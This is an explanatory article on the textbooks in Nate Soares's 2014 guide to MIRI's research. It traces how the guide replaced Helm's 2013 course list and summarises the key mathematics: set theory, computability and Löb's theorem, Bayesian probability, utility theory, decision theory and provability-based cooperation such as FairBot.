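# The textbook recommendations in Nate Soares's "A Guide to MIRI's Research"

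## The 2013 course list and why the guide replaced it

Nate Soares's *A Guide to MIRI's Research* is a study guide for people who want to do mathematical research on the safety of artificial intelligence. Soares wrote it in November 2014 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, called the Singularity Institute until 2013. The guide has a short list of textbooks, and most of the essential ones cover logic, computability and probability. Papers on each of the problems MIRI was then working on follow the textbooks. The guide replaced a broader list of courses that Louie Helm, then on the institute's staff, had put online in 2013. Soares had used that list to get his job.

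MIRI's staff expected that people would eventually build machines more intelligent than themselves, and feared that such a machine would do great harm unless its designers got both its goals and its reasoning right. Self-improvement connects this fear to logic textbooks. An AI that rewrites its own code may do so many times, and one bad rewrite can spoil every later version, so it needs very good grounds for trusting each new version before switching to it. If the new version is smarter, the old one can't work out in detail what it will do and has to reason about it in general terms. Formal proof is the best-understood way to do that with near certainty, but logicians have known since the 1930s that formal systems run into trouble when used to establish their own reliability. MIRI came to call this kind of work agent foundations, the mathematical study of what reliable reasoning and choice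 would be for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about.

The research programme also set aside limits on computing power, which surprised many newcomers. Soares argued in 2014 that even with unlimited (though finite) computing power and a solid understanding of intelligence in general, nobody would know how to specify a system that reliably did good. So MIRI looked first for solutions that assumed such power. Its researchers didn't expect to run these solutions, but hoped they would make clear what the question was. Soares compared this approach to Claude Shannon's, who in 1950 described a procedure for perfect chess that no real machine could carry out. It took another half century of practical work before a computer beat Garry Kasparov, but Shannon had made clear what programmers were trying to approximate.

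A reader defending MIRI held that the ideal case is easier to solve first, and that proving something impossible under ideal conditions makes it unnecessary to look for a practical version. Another reader answered that real constraints often make a problem easier. The travelling salesman problem is hopeless in general for a large number of cities, for example, but a particular map may have symmetries to exploit. This reader also described a fellow graduate student who wrote down axioms for an idealised class of physical theories, proved many pleasing results about them, and then learned from an adviser that only the trivial theory satisfied the axioms. Much of the reading list depends on which reader is right. A recruit needs logic well before engineering if the idealised problem comes first, but can otherwise leave much of the logic until later.

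### Helm's 22 subjects

Helm's *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers* (2013) was posted on LessWrong, a web forum where many of MIRI's staff and supporters discussed its work. It probably appeared some days before 15 January 2013, since other comments on the forum link to it from that date and one early reader urged people to join an online course before "the 13th or 14th-ish". Someone later edited the text, which now uses the name MIRI throughout, whereas Helm and his first commenters wrote "SI", for Singularity Institute.

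"Friendly AI" was the institute's term for an AI that reliably benefits people. Helm wrote that he had first thought of it as a programming problem but came to see it as "mostly a math problem", because nobody had yet formalized most of the theory of self-reference and decision-making. A colleague added in the comments that most of the open problems were still philosophy. The job was to turn them into math problems, as von Neumann and Morgenstern had done for rational choice and Shannon for information, and then solve those. The institute therefore wanted great mathematicians more than great programmers.

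For each subject, Helm listed a course at each of four leading universities (including Berkeley, MIT and Carnegie Mellon), an online course where he could find one, and a textbook for people studying alone. He said that he and his helpers had read nearly all of the textbooks and many competing ones. Helm also used the list to recruit. He said that people who knew most of the material rarely wrote to the institute, and that anyone who did know it should get in touch.

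The 2013 list had 22 subjects. The first two were about the human mind: cognitive science, then heuristics and biases (the study of systematic errors in judgement). The nine computing subjects were functional programming, algorithms, numerical analysis, computability and complexity, quantum computing, parallel computing, program verification, machine learning and artificial intelligence. The eleven mathematical subjects were discrete mathematics, linear algebra, set theory, mathematical logic, combinatorics with discrete probability, Bayesian inference, probability theory, incompleteness, metamathematics, model theory (the study of which mathematical structures make a set of formal sentences true) and category theory (which compares structures across different branches of mathematics). Some general reading followed, including a Harry Potter fan novel about rationality.

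Helm gave a reason for each, but the reasons vary a lot in quality, and his case for functional programming is one of the better ones. Functional programs are built from functions that don't make hidden changes to stored data, which makes it easier for another program to check that the code does what its designer specified. Helm hoped that the first self-modifying AIs would use functional languages, and he recommended program verification later in the list for the same purpose. He included quantum computing because the universe runs on quantum physics, so anyone asking what a machine could efficiently compute in principle has to consider quantum computers as well as classical ones.

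The reason closest to MIRI's later research concerns incompleteness. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with explicitly listed axioms and enough arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some arithmetical statements, and can't prove its own consistency. Helm concluded that a self-improving AI would have to "side-step these theorems", and that a course on them was part of the training for whoever discovered how to do so. For model theory he offered little more than a joke, in which someone sitting next to the eventual discoverer glances at the solution and admires it as a nice bit of model theory.

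### What readers objected to

One commenter pointed out that the list lacked game theory, social choice (the theory of combining people's preferences) and mechanism design (the theory of designing rules for self-interested players). An AI that deals with other agents, or tries to combine what many people want, would need all three. The commenter named four textbooks to fill the gap. Helm's post now ends with a line advising readers to also look into formal epistemology, game theory, decision theory and deep learning, but he recommended no course or book on any of them.

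Others thought the list had too much applied computing. A computer science graduate who had skipped seven of the courses, including numerical analysis and program verification, doubted that Friendliness research at that stage needed more than a passing knowledge of most of them. This reader would have replaced one or more with cryptography, where thousands of mathematician-years of work have shown what "provable security" can and can't do. Another reader thought numerical analysis and parallel computing didn't belong on the list when the field was "light years away" from programming anything.

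The longest dispute was over functional programming. Several programmers objected to Helm's sharp division of languages into two camps. Helm stood by the division but said he didn't want to recommend a lot of programming courses. With prerequisites, the list already came to more than a bachelor's degree. He included one functional course because mathematics and computing degrees usually had none, and people would take plenty of ordinary programming regardless of his advice. That is a reasonable defence of including one course, but it doesn't answer the complaint about parallel computing or numerical analysis.

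On the choice of books Helm was easier to move. Asked why he had picked a discrete mathematics textbook with poor reviews on Amazon, he recalled that the person who suggested it had seen its difficulty as a virtue, on the assumption that the readers would mostly be geniuses. He offered to change it if readers could agree on something better. (Another commenter said the book was perfectly clear, and if anything too wordy.)

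A commenter who liked the list suggested pairing it with an earlier one, Vladimir Nesov's *Recommended Reading for Friendly AI Research* (2010). Nesov's technical reading was nearly all pure mathematics, in a fixed order from elementary category theory to advanced set theory and logic. By November 2011 Nesov had disowned the list's scope and emphasis. Even so, three of its books (Halmos on set theory, Enderton on logic and Munkres on topology) also appear in Soares's guide. The guide is closer to Nesov's list than to Helm's because it emphasizes mathematics over computing.

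### Soares works through the list

In August 2013 Soares was a programmer at Google in Seattle, in his early twenties, with bachelor's degrees in computer science and economics. His account of the next months, *The mechanics of my recent productivity* (2014), describes in detail what he already knew. He had been good at mathematics at school but had chosen not to pursue it. His only university mathematics courses outside the computer science department were multivariable calculus and real analysis, and he had never formally studied mathematical logic. But he wrote that he did not start from a blank slate. He had a firm grip on algorithms and discrete mathematics, had taught himself the functional language Haskell in 2008, had dabbled in type theory and category theory, and had read *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's popular book on self-reference.

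He studied from 11 August to 12 December, usually 30 to 40 hours a week on top of his job, and much less in November, when he was also writing a novel. The total came to just under 500 hours. In that time he read seven textbooks and finished five:

- *Heuristics and Biases*
- *Cognitive Science*
- *Basic Category Theory for Computer Scientists*
- *Naïve Set Theory*
- *Model Theory* (first half)
- *Computability and Logic*
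- *The Logic of Provability* (first half)

Soares did the exercises, skipping those he found tedious, and published reviews as he went. He described *Heuristics and Biases*, a collection of 42 psychology papers, as both dry "like old sand" and mind-blowing. He also reviewed *Naïve Set Theory*, which has about 100 dense pages of mathematics that he didn't find hard.

The order of the books shows that he moved away from Helm's list. He began with its two psychology subjects, biases and cognitive science, then studied category theory and set theory to prepare for model theory. By then several people had told him that the list lacked the books most relevant to MIRI's current research, and he was collecting suggestions from people close to that research. The last two titles came from outside the list. He later judged the first two books "not particularly relevant" to what MIRI was doing, although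 *Heuristics and Biases* had helped him personally.

In December he went to a MIRI workshop on logic, probability and reflection. He was invited for two days, with the option of staying longer if things went well. They did, and he helped the MIRI researcher Benja Fallenstein reach a result on tiling agents, which are agents that can approve and build successors similar to themselves. MIRI made him a research associate, then a full-time research fellow about a month later, and executive director fourteen months after that.

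This is thin evidence for the course list, and Soares himself warned that he was only one person. He was a strong programmer with years of informal reading behind him, and nobody recorded how many others started on the list and gave up. He could report with some authority which books he had ended up using. He advised anyone with a similar background to read *Naïve Set Theory*, then *Computability and Logic*, then the first two chapters of *Model Theory*. One of these books was not on Helm's list and another was to be left mostly unread, and together they are very nearly the core of the guide he published in November 2014.

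### A narrower rule

By 2014 Soares was telling people who asked that the course list was out of date. On 6 November MIRI announced that his guide replaced it. When a reader asked why so many subjects had been dropped, Soares said the main reason was a difference in aim. He thought Helm had collected subjects that "seem useful or somewhat relevant to FAI research" (FAI being Friendly AI) before MIRI began working seriously on the technical questions. Soares's own aim was to list prerequisites "directly necessary to learning and understanding our active technical research".

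Helm's rule allowed almost any subject related to minds, computers or proof, while Soares required a subject to be necessary for a newcomer to follow a particular paper. Soares also included a section of "other tools" for subjects he thought useful but said were not necessary, and he put several of Helm's choices there.

| Subject | Course list | Guide, early versions |
|---|---|---|
| Set theory | Halmos, *Naive Set Theory* | Kept |
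| Computability and complexity | Sipser, *Introduction to the Theory of Computation* | Kept as an optional tool |
| Discrete mathematics | Rosen, *Discrete Mathematics and Its Applications* | Kept as an optional tool |
| Category theory | Pierce, *Basic Category Theory for Computer Scientists* | Kept as an optional tool |
| Mathematical logic | Mendelson, *Introduction to Mathematical Logic* | Replaced by Boolos and co-authors, *Computability and Logic* |
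| Model theory | Chang and Keisler, *Model Theory* | Replaced by Enderton, *A Mathematical Introduction to Logic* |
| Probability | Feller; Mitzenmacher and Upfal | Replaced by Jaynes, *Probability Theory*, with some chapters of Feller as a supplement |
| Cognitive science; heuristics and biases | One book each | Dropped |
| Functional programming, algorithms, numerical analysis, quantum and parallel computing, machine learning | One or more books each | Dropped (machine learning came back later) |
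| Provability logic | None | Added: Boolos, *The Logic of Provability* |
| Decision theory; game theory | Named in the last line, no book | Added: Peterson; Tadelis |
| Type theory; topology | None | Added as optional tools |

The guide dropped eight of Helm's 22 subjects, all in psychology or computing. Soares at first left out the standard artificial intelligence textbook too, but soon put it back after readers protested. He still thought model theory was important, although it looks dropped in the table. He found Chang and Keisler's book "rather brutal", and understanding MIRI's papers on tiling agents required only about its first two chapters, so a gentler introduction to logic would do.

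Some of Helm's books stayed in the guide in smaller roles. A reader's Goodreads list, *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, records 19 titles from an early version of the guide and includes Sipser. Soares recommends four chapters of Feller for the problem of logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what follows from facts one already knows. Rosen's discrete mathematics, the book with the poor Amazon reviews, was still in the guide in July 2017, when a LessWrong *Book Review* (2017) suggested replacing it with *Mathematics for Computer Science*.

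Soares drew one addition, provability logic, from his own autumn of study, and MIRI's researchers were using it heavily. Another addition, game theory, covered a gap that Helm's first readers had pointed out nearly two years earlier. Soares recommended Tadelis's textbook for it, but wrote that he had only heard good things about the book and hadn't read it.

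## The common textbooks: set theory, computability, logic and probability

The guide opens with "the basics", the subjects that every area of MIRI's research draws on. Sections on the open problems come next, each with its own papers and sometimes a textbook. The optional "other tools" follow, and the guide ends with a few books on the motivation for this research.

Soares warned that the guide isn't linear and said that people could read the basics in any order. He advised newcomers to make sure they knew the basics, then choose one problem and study it in depth until they could contribute to it. They could then post results on MIRI's research forum or apply for a workshop, the two usual ways onto the team. He asked them not to "grind away for the sake of grinding away". They should skip what they knew, switch problems if one bored them, and replace or drop any textbook they disliked. Experienced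 mathematicians and AI professionals could skip the textbooks and start with MIRI's papers.

The table lists the basic and optional books in the guide's latest version. The guide recommends only some chapters of three of these books, which shortens the reading a good deal.

| Part | Subject | Authors | Title | Chapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basics | Set theory | Halmos | *Naive Set Theory* | All |
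| Basics | Computability and logic | Boolos, Burgess and Jeffrey | *Computability and Logic* | 1–18 |
| Basics | Probability theory | Jaynes | *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* | 1–4 |
| Basics | Probabilistic inference | Pearl | *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* | 1–5 |
| Basics | Statistics | Wasserman | *All of Statistics* | All |
| Basics | Machine learning | Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David | *Understanding Machine Learning* | All |
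| Basics | Artificial intelligence | Russell and Norvig | *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* | All |
| Optional | Discrete mathematics | Lehman and co-authors | *Mathematics for Computer Science* | All |
| Optional | Linear algebra | Axler | *Linear Algebra Done Right* | All |
| Optional | Type theory | Hindley and Seldin | *Lambda-Calculus and Combinators* | All |
| Optional | Category theory | Pierce | *Basic Category Theory for Computer Scientists* | All |
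| Optional | Topology | Munkres | *Topology* | All |
| Optional | Computability and complexity | Sipser | *Introduction to the Theory of Computation* | All |
| Optional | Program verification | Baier and Katoen | *Principles of Model Checking* | All |

The guide includes statistics mainly for a second research agenda, on machine learning, which MIRI added in 2016. It links to Andrew Ng's online course for practical machine learning and lists Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook as the theoretical alternative. It includes Russell and Norvig's textbook to put MIRI's theoretical work in context. Agent foundations depends much more on the first four books and on a theorem about preferences, for which Soares sent readers to Wikipedia.

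### Sets

Paul Halmos's *Naive Set Theory* dates from 1960 and has 25 chapters of about four small pages each. Halmos starts from a few axioms about sets. Two sets are equal if they have the same members, for example, and for every set there is another that contains all its subsets. He then builds ordered pairs out of sets, functions out of ordered pairs, and finally numbers. Zero is the empty set and each later number is the set of all the numbers before it, so 2 is {0, 1}. Halmos admits that it's disturbing to learn that 7 is both a member and a subset of 8, but with this construction the usual rules of arithmetic become theorems about sets.

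One axiom lets a mathematician form a set using any condition, but only from the members of a set that already exists. Without that restriction, one could form the set of all sets that aren't members of themselves. That set would be a member of itself exactly if it weren't, which is Russell's paradox.

The later chapters are about infinite sets, which can have the same size but different orders. If a person joins the front of an endless queue, its order stays the same. If the person stands behind the whole queue instead, its order changes because it now has a last member. The queue's size stays the same in both cases. Ordinal numbers describe the orders, and cardinal numbers describe the sizes.

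MIRI's researchers needed set theory mostly as a language, since the other textbooks and the papers use it throughout. Soares's *Book Review* of Halmos, from September 2013, was favourable, though he complained that the book was old and presented axioms as facts. He thought of axioms as tools that one picks for a purpose. He tentatively advised finding something equally short but more modern. A commenter suggested a 116-page book from 2002, but fourteen months later Soares still put Halmos in the guide. He had guessed that logic mattered more than set theory for AI research, so a book that covered only the basics was about right.

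Soares also guessed that Halmos's pace would suit someone who had taken ordinary college calculus, which looks optimistic. A software developer with about two months of university mathematics later started on the guide and wrote a *Book Review* of Halmos. He spent at least as much time on other sources as on the book, twice put it down to finish a different one, and postponed the exercises until he had learned how to write proofs. He suggested replacing Halmos, and a commenter on the review preferred Enderton's *Elements of Set Theory*, which is longer and easier to read.

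### From lists to the halting problem

The first eight chapters of *Computability and Logic*, by George Boolos, John Burgess and Richard Jeffrey, cover what a machine can compute, and the next ten apply the results to mathematical proof. Both parts depend on the diagonal argument.

The argument begins with enumerable sets, those whose members fit on a list where each one is a finite distance from the start. Ted Sider's *Math Logic Notes*, lecture notes on an earlier edition, gives 0, 2, 4, … 1, 3, 5, … as an arrangement that fails, because nobody working through it would ever reach 1. The same numbers in their usual order do form such a list. The positive fractions can be listed by writing them in a grid, with n/m in row n and column m, and going through the grid one diagonal at a time. All finite strings of letters can be listed in order of length, with strings of the same length in alphabetical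 order.

No list can contain every set of positive integers. Suppose S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on is a complete list. Let D be the set of positive integers n that are not in Sₙ. If S₁ is the even numbers, then 1 is in D, since 1 isn't even. If S₂ is the prime numbers, then 2 is not in D, since 2 is prime. D differs from every Sₙ because exactly one of the two contains n, so D is missing from the list. Adding D doesn't complete the list, because the same rule then produces another missing set.

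Alan Turing's idealised computer brings this argument to machines. It has an endless tape of squares and a processor that looks at one square at a time. The processor can read, write or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, or halt, and a finite table of instructions fixes what it does. Such a table is a finite string of symbols, so all possible Turing machines fit on a list, M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. The functions on the positive integers don't, by a diagonal argument like the one above, so there must be functions that no Turing machine computes. The halting problem is a specific example:

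1. Suppose there were a machine H that could take any two numbers i and n and report correctly whether Mᵢ ever halts when it starts with input n.
2. Use H to build another machine, C. Given n, C first runs H to find out whether Mₙ halts on input n. If the answer is yes, C goes into an endless loop. If the answer is no, C halts.
3. C is a Turing machine, so it is somewhere on the list. Say it is number k.
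4. Now give C the input k. By its construction, C halts exactly if Mₖ doesn't halt on k. But Mₖ is C, so C halts exactly if it doesn't. H therefore can't exist.

Strictly, this result is only about Turing machines. Extending it to every computer requires Church's thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can compute anything that any mechanical procedure can. Sider points out that nobody can prove this, because "mechanical procedure" isn't an exact term, but every other kind of machine people have devised has been no more powerful. Boolos and his co-authors add some evidence in chapters 5 to 8. They describe a machine that works like an abacus and the recursive functions, which mathematicians build up from a few trivial operations, and show in detail how to translate between these and Turing machines.

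### From the halting problem to consistency

Chapters 9 and 10 introduce first-order logic, the standard formal language of "for all" and "there exists", with exact rules of proof. Chapter 11 describes a Turing machine in that language, using sentences for its instructions and starting tape, and one more for "this machine halts". That last sentence follows from the others if and only if the machine halts. A general method for deciding whether one sentence follows from others would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such method exists.

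After three chapters on models and proofs, the book proves Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. It gives every formula and proof a code number, so that sentences about numbers can also be about proofs. It then uses diagonalization again to show that for any formula A(x) there is a sentence G that the system proves equivalent to A applied to G's own code number. If A(x) is "x has no proof", then G is equivalent to "G has no proof". If the system proved G, it would have proved something false. So a system that proves only truths can't prove G, which makes G true, and it can't prove the negation of G either.

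Chapter 18, the last on Soares's list, is about Löb's theorem. By this theorem, a system that proves "if P is provable, then P" also proves P. It follows that a consistent system can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's result. To see why, let P be 0 = 1. The system can refute 0 = 1, so proving "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to proving "0 = 1 isn't provable", which means that the system is consistent. A system that proved this would, by Löb's theorem, also prove 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent.

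This is a problem for the self-improving AI that MIRI had in mind. If the AI and its successor use the same formal system, then by Löb's theorem the AI can prove "if the successor proves P, then P" only if it can already prove P.

The publisher recommends the fifth edition of *Computability and Logic* (2007) to students without a mathematical background. Soares liked it very much and found it easy because he already knew most of the computability material. He wished he had read it before Chang and Keisler's *Model Theory*, because chapters 9 to 13 explain more slowly what Chang and Keisler "dump" on the reader. He recommended chapters 1 to 18, as the guide still does, and called the rest optional and less polished. He had picked up the book for its final chapter, on provability logic, but that chapter disappointed him.

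One commenter on Soares's review of *Computability and Logic* had followed the first chapter but couldn't do even the first exercise. Soares thought the terminology was probably the obstacle, and suggested working through a few exercises with a friend. Readers studying alone can also find hints for the odd-numbered problems in Burgess's *Instructor's Manual for Computability and Logic*. Soares found more typos in the textbook than in any other he had read, and Burgess lists corrections on a Princeton course page.

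### Probability as an extension of logic

First-order logic has nothing to offer on a statement that is merely likely. E. T. Jaynes, a physicist, wanted to extend logic to cover such statements. He imagined a robot that gives every proposition a degree of plausibility, and laid down some conditions for it. Plausibilities are real numbers. They go up or down with new evidence as common sense expects, and if there are two valid ways to work out an answer, both must give the same one. In chapter 2 he derives the ordinary rules of probability from these conditions, above all the product rule:

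P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | A and C)

The bar means "given". Ordinary deduction is the special case where the probabilities are 0 or 1. If rain always wets the street, a dry street proves that it hasn't rained. Classical logic doesn't let the robot deduce rain from a wet street, but the robot can still treat the wet street as evidence of rain. If it rains on 20% of mornings and the street is wet on 25% of them, the probability of rain given a wet street is 0.20 × 1 / 0.25, or 80%.

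The mathematics in these chapters isn't advanced. The organiser of an online reading group wrote in *Book Club Update and Chapter 1* that rusty high-school mathematics was enough until partway through chapter 6, well past the four chapters on Soares's list. In *jaynes notes 1* (2017), a reader called the derivation in chapter 2 convoluted, complained that Jaynes slips in extra assumptions such as differentiability, and told others to skip it. That is fair advice for anyone who just wants to calculate, but the derivation is also Jaynes's argument that a consistent reasoner has to use probability, which mattered more to MIRI than it does to most readers.

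If B follows from A, Jaynes's robot assigns B probability 1 as soon as it is given A, however long the proof is. No real machine can do this. The robot would assign probability 1 to the correct trillionth digit of pi without calculating anything, whereas a real reasoner with no time to calculate would do better to give each possible digit a probability of 1/10. Jaynes thought that Gödel's theorem would come to look like a platitude, because an undecidable statement only shows that the axioms contain too little information, and probability theory is made for such cases. Soares, however, treated uncertainty about mathematical facts as an open problem.

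Judea Pearl's 1988 book is about doing this kind of reasoning with many variables at once. Four yes-or-no variables have 16 combinations, so a complete table of their probabilities needs 15 numbers (the last follows from the rest). Pearl draws an arrow from each variable to those that depend on it directly, and then needs only the probability of each variable given the ones that point to it. For example, suppose a burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm, and a neighbour phones depending only on whether the alarm rings. Pearl's method then needs eight numbers: one each for burglary and earthquake, four for the alarm and two for the neighbour. The reduction is much larger with ten or twenty variables.

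Suppose that on a given night the chance of a burglary is 1% and the chance of an earthquake 2%, independently of each other. The alarm rings with probability 90% if there is a burglary (with or without an earthquake), 30% if there is only an earthquake, and 0.1% if there is neither. The total probability that it rings is

0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × (0.02 × 0.3 + 0.98 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0159

and the burglary accounts for 0.009 of this. When the alarm rings, the probability of a burglary therefore rises from 1% to about 57%. If the radio then reports an earthquake, it falls to 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.99 × 0.3), or about 3%. The earthquake explains the alarm, even though earthquakes and burglaries have nothing to do with each other.

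In 2014, when the guide listed a different book on such networks, Soares wrote that causal models mattered in nearly all of MIRI's subfields. A reader had suggested adding Pearl's later book *Causality*, but Soares declined because he thought it was dense and didn't expect it to add much.

### Preferences and utility

Probabilities alone don't tell an agent what to do. For that the guide relies on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and Soares wrote that all of MIRI's research areas use it. The theorem is about preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is any set of outcomes with a probability for each. It has four axioms:

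- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** an agent that likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, likes L at least as much as N.
- **Continuity:** if M is between L and N in the agent's ranking, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers L to M, it also prefers a mixture of L with some third lottery to the same mixture with M in place of L.

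If an agent's preferences obey all four, there is a way to give every outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The numbers are unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Suppose an agent likes a car best, then a bicycle, then nothing. Give the car utility 1 and nothing utility 0. Continuity implies that some chance of the car is exactly as good to the agent as getting the bicycle for certain. Say it is 20%, so the bicycle has utility 0.2. Now suppose the agent must choose between a 50% chance of the bicycle and a 15% chance of the car. By independence, the agent can swap the bicycle for a 20% chance of the car, so the first option is as good as a 10% chance of the car, and the agent must take the second.

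The theorem interested MIRI because it applies to an agent of any design, including one much more intelligent than its designers, provided that its preferences obey the axioms. Soares called it the "most expressive framework we have" for describing very powerful agents. But he also wrote in 2014 that many people expected to have to abandon it eventually ("many" later became "some"), and a surprised reader asked why. Soares took two of the objections seriously. One was to the continuity axiom, because an agent might care so much about one thing that it would not risk losing it, however small the chance, for any amount of something else. The other was that an agent that lets its programmers correct it may not fit the framework.

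The reader thought the continuity objection failed because nearly every action slightly changes the chances of what matters most. An agent like this would therefore never act on its lesser preferences and might as well drop them, and its remaining preferences would obey the axiom. Soares said he would be more willing to agree once he understood how an agent should treat tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. He thought there was about a 15% chance that the framework would prove inadequate, and expected that estimate to change a lot. A 15% chance is quite high for a framework that every research area used, but it is hardly a reason for a student to skip it.

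### Optional tools and the mission

Soares argued for the optional subjects on the grounds that different parts of mathematics are deeply connected, so somebody who knows one very well will find uses for it almost anywhere. Some of these subjects are more closely connected to AI. Type theory, which can replace set theory as a foundation for mathematics, treats computer programs and mathematical proofs in much the same way. One reader suggested the book on homotopy type theory, a newer version with links to topology. Soares thought it was a fine substitute but warned that it tended to send people "down the homotopy rabbit hole". MIRI wasn't doing program verification on real software, but he wanted researchers to know what the methods could and couldn't do.

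The guide assumes the reader already agrees with MIRI's aims, and leaves the arguments for them to three books listed at the end. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives an overview of why many people consider the problem important and urgent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wrote the other two. *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* collects six volumes of his essays on the philosophy and cognitive science behind MIRI's view of AI. In *Inadequate Equilibria*, he uses microeconomics to ask when a society is likely to have overlooked something important, such as a line of research, and when an ambitious outsider can expect to do better.

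## How the guide linked textbooks to MIRI's open problems

The guide describes six open problems. It recommends textbooks for decision theory and Vingean reflection, and four extra chapters on probability for logical uncertainty. MIRI picked these problems partly because few people were studying them. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), MIRI's technical agenda, called program verification crucial but left it out because an active community was already working on it. Such neglected problems as the six in the guide rarely have textbooks, so the books in this part of the guide mostly teach the mathematics that the papers use.

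### Decision theory

Soares imagines somebody who has the complete code of a universe, the code of an agent inside it, a list of the agent's possible actions and a ranking of outcomes. This person must identify the agent's best action. In his example, the outcomes, from best to worst, are Hi, Med and Lo, and the agent can output One, Two or Three.

| Action | Outcome in the agent's model | Actual outcome |
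|---|---|---|
| One | Lo | Lo |
| Two | Hi | Med |
| Three | Med | Hi |

The agent looks up Hi in its model, outputs Two and gets Med, although Three yields Hi. The obvious method, working out what would happen after each action and choosing the best, requires asking what would happen if the agent output Three. But the agent is a fixed program inside another fixed program and always outputs Two, so assuming that it outputs Three contradicts the code. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so "if the agent outputs Three, the outcome is Hi" and "if the agent outputs Three, the outcome is Lo" are both true.

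A programmer could replace the agent with one that outputs Three and run the universe again. That works here, but it's less clear what to replace if the universe also contains copies of the agent or other programs that have read its code.

Vladimir Slepnev described how this can mislead an agent that has the right model and chooses by looking for proofs. Suppose the agent first looks for a proof of the statement "if I output Two, the outcome is Med, and if I output Three, the outcome is Lo", and outputs Two if it finds one. If it does find one, the statement is true, because outputting Two does lead to Med and the agent never outputs Three. So the agent's formal system proves "if this statement is provable, it is true", and by Löb's theorem it proves the statement itself. The agent finds that proof and settles for Med. One remedy is for the agent to take any action that it can prove it won't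 take, so that a sound system can't prove that the agent won't take an action. The guide links to a version of this remedy by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, which Soares calls "somewhat unsatisfactory".

The guide recommends learning standard decision theory from Martin Peterson's *An Introduction to Decision Theory* or Luke Muehlhauser's shorter online FAQ, which has more on Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a very reliable predictor offers someone two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if the predictor expected the person to leave the $1,000 behind, and is otherwise empty. Under causal decision theory, a leading standard theory, only what an action causes matters. The boxes' contents are already fixed, so the theory recommends taking both, and people who follow it usually get $1,000. Soares also worried that a self-modifying AI that reasons badly about what would happen if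 it acted differently may use the same reasoning to decide against fixing some of its flaws.

MIRI's researchers preferred updateless decision theory, which Slepnev and Wei Dai developed with others. It does better on problems of this kind, but it is vulnerable to misleading proofs, and in one puzzle, agents that use it seem to do better if they are less intelligent.

### Provability logic and cooperation

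The guide includes Steven Tadelis's *Game Theory*, which Soares hadn't read, because many of the open problems in decision theory involve several agents. It offers Scott Alexander's introduction on LessWrong as an alternative. Since MIRI's models of several agents relied heavily on provability logic, the guide also recommends chapters 1–5 of George Boolos's *The Logic of Provability*, and chapters 6–9 for enthusiastic readers.

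Provability logic writes □P for "P is provable" in a system such as Peano arithmetic, or PA, the standard axioms for whole numbers. It uses three facts about such a system:

- If the system proves P, it also proves □P.
- The system proves that if □(P → Q) and □P, then □Q.
- The system proves that if □P, then □□P.

These are enough to prove Löb's theorem. Suppose the system proves □P → P.

1. By diagonalization there is a sentence L that the system proves equivalent to □L → P.
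2. If L is provable, then □L → P is provable too. But □L is also provable, by the third fact, so P is provable. The system can follow this argument, so it proves □L → □P.
3. Together with □P → P, this gives □L → P.
4. That is equivalent to L. So the system proves L, and therefore also □L.
5. From □L and step 3, it proves P.

Patrick LaVictoire's *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* (2015) explains why so many of the institute's papers cite this 1955 theorem. The theorem captures the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world.

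*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) is about a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. For example, they might get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Whatever the other does, each player gets more by defecting, so both defect and get 1. In the paper, the players are programs that can read each other's code.

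Earlier writers had found a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. It is safe, but adding a comment to one copy's code is enough to make both copies defect. A program that simulates its opponent doesn't work either, because two of them would simulate each other forever. Barasz and colleagues used FairBot, which cooperates exactly when it finds a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates with it. If PA proves only truths, no opponent can exploit FairBot. To see what happens when two FairBots meet, let A be "the first cooperates" and B "the second cooperates".

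1. From the code of the two programs, PA proves □B → A and □A → B.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable. By step 1, both are then true. So PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".
4. Each FairBot therefore finds the proof it is looking for, and both cooperate.

Slepnev was the first to prove this. The result is surprising because mutual defection looks just as consistent with the code. The FairBots cooperate because they need a proof to cooperate but not to defect. By the same argument, two programs that defected only on finding a proof of the other's defection would both defect. The two FairBots needn't be copies or even be written in the same programming language.

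FairBot's weakness is that it also cooperates with programs that cooperate with everyone, when it could safely defect. PrudentBot also requires a proof that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. It looks for this second proof in PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. It needs the extra axiom to prove that FairBot meets this requirement, because FairBot defects against an unconditional defector only when no proof of cooperation exists, and PA can't prove that anything is unprovable in PA without proving its own consistency.

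The first five chapters of Boolos are enough for these arguments. The general method for working out what any two such programs will do also uses a fixed-point theorem, which Boolos doesn't cover until chapter 8, so a reader who wants to follow the whole paper probably counts as enthusiastic. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extended this kind of cooperation to programs with limited computing power, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) still uses the FairBot argument.

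### Logical uncertainty

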